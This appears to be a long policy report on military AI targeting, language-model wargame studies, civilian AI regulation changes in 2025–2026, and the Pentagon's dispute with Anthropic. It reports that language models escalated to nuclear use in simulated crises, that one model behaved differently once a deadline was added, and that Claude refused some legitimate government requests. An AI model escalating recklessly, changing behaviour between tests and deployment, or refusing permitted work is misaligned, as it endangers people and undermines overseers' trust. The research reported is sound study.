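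Shabibi also describes a case in which better detection made the outcome worse. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in a strike on it. The strike killed two men and tore off a third man's arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home, but the military rejected his claim.

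Critics distinguish between hitting a target accurately and choosing the right one. The missile at Minab appears to have hit the building that planners had selected. Opinio Juris quotes the scholars Renic and Schwarz, who see "target expansion, not refinement" as the purpose of systems such as Lavender. It also cites the objection that even a perfect system would violate people's dignity by reducing them to data points in a list of targets. Defenders could reply that killing people with artillery is no more respectful. At a congressional hearing in September 2026, witnesses warned that a person's approval may not amount to control when AI leaves less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

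Much of this disagreement is about what commanders do with the time they save. If software makes an analyst ten times faster, a commander can pursue ten times as many targets or examine each one much more carefully. The available evidence suggests that Israel and the United States mostly pursued more targets. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, so companies do not build them. A government could require such features in its next contract without giving up AI.

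### Lower safety standards

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, published in April 2025, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argue that talk of an arms race has led the Pentagon to accept less proof of safety for military AI than it demands of other technology.

Khlaaf and West compare AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped found modern risk analysis during the Cold War. In his method, society first decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers then show that a system stays below that threshold. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure the risk and others should decide what is acceptable, but Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now do both.

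Engineers often express such thresholds as safety integrity levels. A protective function may fail in up to one in ten emergencies at the lowest of the four levels, and in no more than one in 10,000 at the highest. Lavender's reported 10% error rate would sit at the bottom of this scale, although the comparison is loose because the scale rates safety equipment, not lists of suspects.

Khlaaf and West use the term "safety revisionism" for AI companies' practice of borrowing engineering terms and changing their meaning. In engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for one use in one setting. AI companies have applied the term to broad assurances, for example that a model will not try to undermine its developers' safety measures. A commander could not learn from such an assurance how often the model mistakes a school for a barracks.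 Khlaaf and West want military AI to be certified the way aviation regulators certify aircraft, with each design assessed against specific requirements.

The Pentagon set up Task Force Lima to work out how to evaluate language models and similar systems. It tested general capabilities rather than specific uses, and the Pentagon then replaced it with a unit for rapid experiments. The Navy's chief information officer had warned that commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations.

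Later events have mostly strengthened the argument. In January 2026 Hegseth promised an "AI-first" strategy. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports government auditors' finding that, in February, the office that oversees the Pentagon's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts. This resembles the race models, in which rivals who fear losing cut their precautions, but a wish to save staff and money could also explain it.

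The argument is weakest on human error. Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a standard for AI because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. A commander will still want to know whether the software makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaces. If it does, a strict threshold could lead to more deaths by keeping it out of use. Testing each system for its intended use would show both how it fails and whether it makes fewer mistakes than staff.

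### Language models in simulated crises

Since about 2023, researchers have also put language models in charge of imaginary countries in simulations. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes an early experiment in which copies of the same model ran eight fictional countries for 14 turns. The study tested five models that are now very old: GPT-4, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2. All five tended to escalate in ways that were hard to predict, and they often built up arms. A few runs ended in nuclear attacks, mostly with the version that lacked safety training.

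Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a more demanding test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed state in six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn the model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, and only the side whose choice was replaced was told that this was an accident.

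| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes, or went further | Reached full nuclear war | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender, even when losing badly. Opponents seldom gave in to nuclear threats, backing down after only 25% of nuclear-level moves. Full nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser nuclear action.

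The most useful result for anyone testing these systems is that GPT-5.2 behaved differently when it faced a deadline. Without one, it was cautious and lost every game against another model. When a scenario set a final turn, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won most of them. A model that seems restrained in one test may therefore behave very differently if a deadline is added or changed. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so they may not explain the whole change.

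Such games are poor forecasts of what states will do. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, whereas these models did so in almost every game. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, or that humanity has been lucky and the nuclear taboo is weaker than it looks. The design also encouraged boldness, because the games had winners and losers, the leaders had no voters or frightened colleagues, and some instructions included a warning to a rising power that its opportunity might not come again. With only 21 games, one or two odd results can shift the percentages considerably.

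The games are better evidence about the advice an officer might get from a language model. Payne also discusses an earlier comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, who found models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and very sensitive to how the researchers described it. That sensitivity may make the problem easier to reduce. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two simple, non-technical changes to an earlier wargame greatly reduced escalation, and it calls demands to restrict such models premature. A staff that asks a model for options under time pressure and gets only aggressive ones is a more realistic danger than a chatbot launching nuclear weapons, which nobody in this debate proposes to allow.

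### Escalation that neither side wants

Software much simpler than a language model could also lead two states into an accidental war. Suppose two rival navies patrol the same strait with armed drones, both with defences set to fire at anything that appears to be attacking. One system mistakes a turning drone for an attack and shoots it down. The other side's system correctly detects the shot and fires back at the launcher. By the time the commanders learn what has happened, both sides have losses, and each has data showing that the other fired on it.

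Faster reactions allow more chances for error before anyone can intervene. Suppose each exchange carries a 2% chance that a system misreads something harmless as an attack, and the two governments need half an hour to contact each other. If the systems react every ten minutes, there are three exchanges in that time and about a 6% chance of at least one such error. If they react every minute, there are 30 exchanges and the chance rises to about 45%. The damage can also grow. If each response is 10% stronger than the one before, the thirtieth is about 16 times as strong as the first.

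The accidents in Payne's simulated crises show why explanations might not help. At least one accident occurred in 86% of the games. The side responsible for an accident knew it was a mistake, but its opponent saw only the attack, and some models reasoned that they could exploit the impression an accident had made. Real governments can telephone each other, but one that has just lost a ship may not believe the explanation.

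Human judgement has sometimes broken such a chain. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched a handful of missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more. But people under pressure also make mistakes. In 1988 the overwhelmed crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Good software might have identified the airliner correctly. Faster analysis can also give leaders more time to think, if they choose to use the time that way.

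Governments can lower the risk by limiting automatic fire to incoming missiles, or by requiring a person to confirm any attack on a crewed ship or on another state's territory. Waiting for confirmation protects both sides, but a side that waits alone is at the greatest disadvantage, because its drones may be destroyed before anyone confirms an attack. Some states may even want less human control. Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz which suggest that nuclear threats can be more credible when an automated system backs them, because people would find it harder to call off the attack.

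## Safety institutes, rights rules and economic policy, 2025–2026

While their armed forces were using AI, governments were also rewriting their civilian AI policies. In 2025 Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes and gave them tasks closer to national security. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI, and Colorado replaced a broad law against algorithmic discrimination before it took effect. The White House spent the year trying to override state AI laws. Different people argued for these changes and gave different reasons, although the close timing made them look like one movement.

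### Google's weapons pledge and the Paris summit

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of uses it had promised to avoid from its AI principles. The list had been in place since the Maven protest and included weapons and surveillance that broke international norms. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika cited a global competition for leadership in AI and wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". The new principles still promised respect for international law and human rights, but a defence contract can satisfy that general promise, whereas the old list ruled some contracts out. Google also had a commercial reason, since OpenAI had dropped its ban on military uses a year earlier and was by then working with the arms maker Anduril.

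A week later, about 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on open, inclusive and ethical AI at the AI Action Summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and attacked excessive regulation. According to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, the British government complained that the text lacked "practical clarity" and did too little on the harder questions of national security. Computing took the refusal as a hint that Britain would look to lightly regulated innovation for economic growth.

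### New names for two safety institutes

The British government launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and promised that it would examine every kind of risk, from bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI. At the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

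In June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that Lutnick was turning the American safety institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| UK: risks to study | Everything from bias and misinformation to loss of control | Mainly weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse |
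| US: risks to study | Those to national security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
| US: role abroad | Leading an international network of safety institutes | Guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments |

The British change is the clearest case of a mandate moving from civilian concerns to security. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, run jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. How much civilian work it gave up is less clear. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* explains that "safety" had also covered misinformation from chatbots and AI's effects on society. But Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said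 it had focused on security from the start. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee that the new name simply described this focus better.

Some evidence supports their account. The institute kept studying effects on society, and in December 2025 its researchers published a large experiment in Science on how chatbots change people's political opinions. A ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025) also left open the possibility that models might cause harm without a malicious user. By 2026 the AI Security Institute was part of the Cabinet Office and described its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI, mentioning neither security nor bias. The renaming probably ended little existing research on discrimination, but it ruled out an expansion at the institute, which was the British body best placed to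 do that work because the regulators that enforce equality and privacy law lack its access to unreleased models.

Critics saw a larger shift. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* treated the defence partnership as a sign that Britain was turning to the use of frontier AI by its own armed forces and intelligence services. In *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus* (2025), Lilly Pijnenburg Muller, a researcher on cybersecurity policy, traces the change to the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, which some British officials called a "Sputnik moment". Muller describes policymakers who were caught off guard and fitted AI into their existing cybersecurity frameworks, with considerable guidance from Silicon Valley. If Muller is right, officials turned to security partly because they already had institutions and expertise in it, and the shift can be explained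 without a foreign rival.

In Washington, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He was accusing his predecessors of using security to justify restrictions on companies, which is nearly the opposite of what critics of securitisation say. Yet most of the tasks he then gave the centre concerned national security, including testing foreign models for backdoors and assessing the state of international AI competition. A few months earlier, Wired had reported that the institute's new agreements with outside researchers had dropped any mention of AI safety or fairness and added a request to reduce "ideological bias". Fairness therefore seems to have been dropped more because of the administration's politics than because of defence needs.

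*Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics* (Carvao, 2025) argued that the renaming put speed and global competitiveness above long-term risk and public accountability. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (MacKenzie), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation saw the institute's core mission as continuing under a different name. Both readings are reasonable, because the 2025 text kept tests for dangerous capabilities but dropped individual rights.

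On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI was renamed again, this time as CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" and put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of it (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

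The centre's security mandate has not made it strong, and there is little sign so far that the move towards security has brought more resources for testing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) calls it a "tiny" division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the White House recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally, although the centre is supposed to be an independent part of the Commerce Department. Some technical work continues. In October, Scale AI published a test of the risks that models pose in chemistry, the first from its partnership with the centre (FedScoop, 2026, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*).

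### Britain's military AI plans

Britain has put far more effort into military AI. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes an agreement with Ukraine that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, signed on his first foreign trip, on 24 August 2026. The agreement made Britain the first foreign partner with access to Ukraine's Avengers AI Labs and lets it train its military systems on battlefield data. In return, Britain offers Ukraine the help of its AI industry and researchers. A month later, Burnham announced a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy, meant to help the two countries' forces work together. The government's Defence Investment Plan allocates more than $6.6 billion to autonomous systems by 2030.

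Cole and Wilkinson accept that Britain needs these systems, but want mandatory testing and more openness about how the armed forces use them. They point to a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in that war from a weapon with no human involvement. They also worry about dependence on American technology, which people in Westminster fear could be turned off with "kill switches".

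There is little sign that these plans took anything from civilian AI policy. NATO members have promised to spend 3.5% of national income on core defence by 2035, and British military AI would have qualified for that money whatever happened to the safety institute. Parliament did loosen its limits on fully automated decisions about people in June 2025, but ministers presented that law as a way to raise economic growth.

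### Europe's postponed duties

The EU made its largest change to the AI Act through the "digital omnibus", a package that amends several digital laws. The European Commission proposed it in November 2025 to cut compliance costs and help innovation, according to CADE's *EU's Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules*. The European Parliament approved the AI part on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. That part came into force on 27 July.

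High-risk systems sold on their own, such as hiring software, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, 16 months later than planned. AI built into products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months. The Act generally exempts high-risk systems that companies put on the market before the duties begin, unless the design later changes significantly, so hiring software sold in 2027 could stay outside the rules for years.

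Parliament and the member states wanted to postpone the duties until European technical standards were available, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on digital omnibus gets green light*. A company can show that it meets the Act's requirements by following these standards, but the standards bodies had not finished writing them. Without them, a small firm would have had to work out for itself what counted as adequate accuracy or human oversight. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, which announced the final vote, gave competitiveness as a broader reason and cited reports by former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. Neither the Council nor the Commission argued that Europe had to weaken its hiring rules to defend itself.

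The omnibus also strengthened the Act in places, though some readers called it a retreat. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that it withdrew nothing already in force and raised the number of banned practices from eight to ten. From 2 December 2026 the Act bans systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. Users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, had caused a scandal by producing such images. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also lists a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, and more enforcement powers for the Commission's AI Office. National Law Review warns companies against treating the omnibus as a general pause.

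Civilian protections could be weakened further. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, Parliament was working on a separate data protection omnibus in May 2026. Data protection law covers many more people than the high-risk rules do.

### Colorado's law and the attempts at federal override

The United States has no general federal law on AI and civil rights, so most of the binding rules come from the states. Colorado adopted the most comprehensive of them in 2024. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026), the law would have required employers to have a programme to manage risks, carry out impact assessments and annual reviews, and make disclosures about algorithmic discrimination. It never took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement, which applies from 1 January 2027.

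To illustrate what Colorado gave up, suppose an employer's software scores 500 job applicants, and a recruiter reads the top 50 applications and interviews 20 people. Under the new law, the employer must tell applicants that it uses such software. If the score contributed more than trivially to a rejection, the employer must also give the rejected applicant an explanation in plain language and let them correct false information, such as a wrong employment date. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that the right to correct does not cover opinions, predictions or the score itself.

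These rights help one applicant at a time. The 2024 law would also have made the employer assess whether the software was likely to discriminate, for instance by giving older applicants lower scores. A 58-year-old who sees only her own rejection can't discover that. The privacy group EPIC complained that the replacement law had removed "many important safety and testing requirements", as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the new law as a shift of focus from the technology to its real-world results. That is hard to reconcile with dropping the assessments, which were a way to find out those results.

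Business groups want more changes. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asks for at least 12 months to comply after Colorado publishes its final rules, and objects that the state has not estimated their cost. Technology and banking groups have also pressed the state to revisit the rules, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

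Meanwhile, the federal government had been trying to remove such laws nationwide. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike out a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. That month the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which recommended that federal agencies direct AI money away from states with burdensome rules. It also recommended removing references to misinformation and diversity from the government's voluntary guidance on AI risk. Republican leaders then considered adding an override of state laws to the annual defence bill, but left it out.

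On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). The order opens by describing a "race with adversaries for supremacy" and says American companies need freedom from "cumbersome regulation" to win. It objects to 50 different sets of state rules and to laws that it says force "ideological bias" into models, citing Colorado's as an example. It required the Justice Department to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and states with "onerous" AI laws could lose some federal broadband money.

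The administration has followed this up several times.

- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".
- In April the Justice Department joined a lawsuit that xAI had brought against Colorado.
- In July the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted.

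EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. By late November 2026, no court had settled the question and Congress had passed no law to settle it.

### Jobs and wages

Governments have done much less about AI's effects on employment than about its effects on rights, and they have mostly studied the problem or paid for training. Under the American AI Action Plan, the Department of Labor would study AI's effects on the labour market and fund quick retraining for people who lose their jobs. The plan also aimed to increase the number of electricians and technicians available to build data centres, so part of its employment policy served the AI race as much as it served workers. Britain has promised free AI training for ten million workers by 2030. Neither government has created a benefit for workers displaced by AI or a measure to protect their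 wages.

Some American states have started to ask employers whether AI was involved in mass layoffs. Connecticut has required employers to answer in their official layoff notices since 1 October 2026, as Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*. New York added a similar question to its form in 2025, and no employer answered yes in the first few months. That might mean AI had eliminated few jobs, or that companies did not want to admit it.

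Such notices may also miss AI's effect on hiring. Economists at Stanford found in 2025 that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones, while their pay had changed little. In March 2026 Anthropic's economists found no systematic rise in unemployment among the most exposed workers, but they saw signs that employers had slowed their hiring of young people in those occupations. Anthropic sells AI and is not a neutral observer, though the second finding does not serve its interests. If employers respond to AI mainly by not replacing people who leave, there will be no layoffs to report, and the people who would have been hired may never know they were affected.

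Proposals for firmer rules have run into objections about cost. In September 2025 California's legislature sent Governor Gavin Newsom a bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on software to discipline or fire people. Newsom, a Democrat who had signed other AI rules, vetoed it in October because he thought it placed overly broad requirements on businesses that used harmless tools. He did not cite defence or China. Colorado's new law does cover automated decisions about a person's pay.

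### Who argued for each change

| Change | Main advocates | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Google drops its weapons pledge | Google's executives | Competition between states |
| UK institute drops bias from its focus | The technology secretary | Security, crime and growth |
| US institute drops individual rights | The commerce secretary | Innovation, national security, opposition to "censorship" |
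| EU delays its high-risk duties | The Commission, member states and most of Parliament | Compliance costs and late standards |
| Colorado replaces its 2024 law | Employers, technology companies and the governor | Compliance costs |
| White House tries to override state laws | The president, the Justice Department and AI companies | The race with adversaries, compliance costs, ideology |

Nobody in these six cases argued that the armed forces needed a particular civilian rule removed. Where security came up, it was either as a new task for an institution or as part of the broader idea that a country has to beat its rivals in AI.

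People who think security displaced rights can reply that this broader idea is the problem. Jane Duncan, a professor of digital society, argues that governments have stretched national security from imminent threats to national interests in general, including trade. In *We need to stop the spies abusing Silicon Valley's runaway AI* (Duncan), she gives the American race with China as a leading example and says the result is more power for the executive and weaker oversight. The case against Colorado fits this description well. The Justice Department (2026) claimed that laws like Colorado's "threaten national and economic security", although the law covered things like mortgages, student admissions and job applications.

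Once security includes the economy, almost any deregulation can count as a security measure, even if its supporters only wanted fewer rules and used the race as a convenient argument. In Colorado the wish for fewer rules came first. Polis had doubts when he signed the original law in May 2024, and he asked the legislature to amend it because of its effects on business. The legislature postponed it in August 2025, four months before Trump's order. The state's attorney general was also sceptical of it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Federal pressure may still have sped up the law's replacement, since Polis signed the new version only 20 days after the Justice Department joined the lawsuit.

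Supporters of a ban on state AI laws told US senators that a patchwork of rules would help China, but 99 senators voted to drop the ban. An attempt to pass it through the annual defence bill also failed. These failures suggest that the race argument is not enough by itself to get an unpopular measure passed. In Europe, a large majority voted to delay the AI rules with little talk of defence. Concern about compliance costs was evidently enough to win that vote, although Draghi's case for competitiveness rests partly on Europe's fear of falling behind the United States and China.

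Ideology explains a different part of the pattern. In the United States, rules against discrimination lost the most ground, while rules to protect children did well. Trump's order told officials not to propose overriding state child safety laws. If security had displaced civilian concerns only by taking up officials' time, those concerns would probably have suffered more or less equally. The Justice Department attacked Colorado's law as "woke DEI (diversity, equity and inclusion) ideology". Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) describes the department's legal claim that the law would make developers discriminate by race and sex to avoid unequal results. People who hold that view would oppose the law even without AI competition from China.

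The security agenda probably made the most difference at Google and the British institute. Without tension between states, Google would have found it much harder to defend dropping its pledge, and Kyle would have had little reason to announce a new mandate at a security conference. The agenda also mattered inside American security agencies, where Trump abolished the 2024 safeguards, citing competitors' progress. It probably strengthened the White House's campaign against state laws but was not the main cause, and it seems to have mattered little in Brussels.

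### Civilian rules that advanced

Several civilian protections grew stronger in the same two years. Illinois has applied its civil rights law to AI in employment since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models, takes effect a year later, according to the AI Law Tracker. A Colorado law on AI in health care came into force in August 2026 (Wilson, 2026, *Dozens of New Colorado Laws Went Into Effect Yesterday*). Colorado also passed a law on chatbot safety.

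California's rules on automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027, the same day as Colorado's new law. They give people more power than Colorado does, because a business must generally offer either a way to opt out or an appeal to a person who can reverse the decision. But they cover fewer decisions, because they apply only when software substantially replaces human judgement, as Zweifel-Keegan explains. In the example of the 500 applicants, California's rules would probably cover the 450 whose applications nobody read, but they would not cover the people whose applications the recruiter properly reviewed, even if their scores influenced the result. California's privacy agency narrowed the rules in 2025 after businesses complained about the cost.

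Support in Congress for completely overriding state AI laws has weakened. A bipartisan House proposal in June 2026 would have set those laws aside for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). In July its two leading authors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, backed the narrower FRONTIER Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage risks, report serious incidents and accept independent audits. The bill would stop states from adding their own duties for developers in those three areas, but it would not affect state laws on businesses that use AI, such as employers and lenders. Obernolte's reasons for the bill include protection from catastrophe, clear rules for developers and American leadership (Ripon Advance, 2026, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to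 set national rules for advanced AI*).

None of this is law. By mid-September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and on 19 November Trahan proposed replacing the FRONTIER Act's limit on states with a federal minimum. States could then keep any law that protected people better than the federal one, though Congress would still have to settle who decides which laws qualify.

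## The US government's security powers over AI companies, 2026

In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon argued that the armed forces needed a particular safeguard removed. The safeguard was two contract terms that barred the use of the company's model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. Nobody had made that kind of argument in the civilian policy changes described above. When Anthropic refused to drop the terms, the government used powers that Congress had created to keep saboteurs out of federal computer systems. Later in the year it used other security powers to influence which AI models companies could release. Congress had passed no general law on frontier models, so the government used these powers to do some of what such a law might have done.

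### The Pentagon's "AI-first" memo

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every part of the armed forces to become "AI-first". His six-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), was one of three the Pentagon issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Hegseth wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins". In a passage about building systems from replaceable parts, he used the phrase "AI arms race" as if nobody disputed it. In a speech three days later, he contrasted America's "peacetime science fair" with its adversaries' "wartime arms race", according to Asianet Newsable's *US to become 'AI-first' warfighting force to ensure military lead*.

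The memo names no adversary. Hegseth claimed that the United States was already ahead, and he attributed the race to the pace of innovation at American companies. The memo refers to classified annexes, which may contain evidence about China or Russia. Its public text is good evidence that the United States intends to build up quickly, but only weak evidence that it is doing so in response to a rival's build-up.

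Hegseth set up seven projects, each under a single leader who had to demonstrate a first result within six months. One was to give AI models to all three million of the department's military and civilian staff. Another was to develop AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. These agents were meant for managing battles, up to and including "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to striking it. He also wanted the armed forces to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of public release.

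To save time, Hegseth told officials to remove "blockers" in areas such as testing, certification and contracting. A new Barrier Removal Board could waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials were to treat delay as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not always do what people intend. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts this kind of choice from a leader who fears a close rival. Hegseth may simply have believed that the old procedures added more delay than safety, but he gave no estimate of the risk from delay or from imperfect alignment.

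Another order led to the conflict with Anthropic. Under a heading that dismissed "utopian idealism", Hegseth told officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. A company that signed such a contract could not bar the Pentagon from any lawful use of its AI. Hegseth also rejected models with "ideological 'tuning'" and told officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo, presumably including the 2020 principles, with their promise to minimise unintended bias.

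### Anthropic's contract and its two limits

Until then Anthropic had been a trusted supplier. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits that followed, sets out the history. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and Google, OpenAI and xAI received similar awards.

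Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than those for ordinary customers, and they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on "lethal autonomous warfare", but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either. It could not see what military users typed, and it could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

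In autumn 2025 the two sides began negotiating over putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for its whole staff. The Pentagon asked to be allowed to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, until early March.

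Anthropic defended the limit on weapons by arguing that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could have grave consequences. It defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that existing law was not written with AI in mind. For example, American agencies have bought people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. A team of analysts could use such records to follow a few hundred people, whereas a model could combine them with other data to profile almost everyone. If each purchase was lawful, "all lawful uses" might well include the profiles.

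The Pentagon mainly objected to a supplier deciding what the armed forces may do. A spokesman said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. Michael also had practical worries. He recalled a December meeting in which Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to go beyond one of the limits. Waiting for a supplier's answer during a crisis would be a serious problem for any military, even if the supplier nearly always said yes.

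Michael also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that restrictions built into Claude had also stopped it more than once from doing what government users asked. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

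### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow Claude to be used for all lawful purposes. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government require companies to fill defence orders. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

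At 3.47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency in a post on his social network to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, this barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer its customers' emails.

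Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March under two laws, for reasons Michael had set out in a four-page memo the day before. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract they were still negotiating and wrote that "we are very close here".

| Measure | Effect | Legal basis | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump's post, 27 February | All federal agencies stop using Anthropic's products | None stated | August ruling went against most of the agencies that carried it out |
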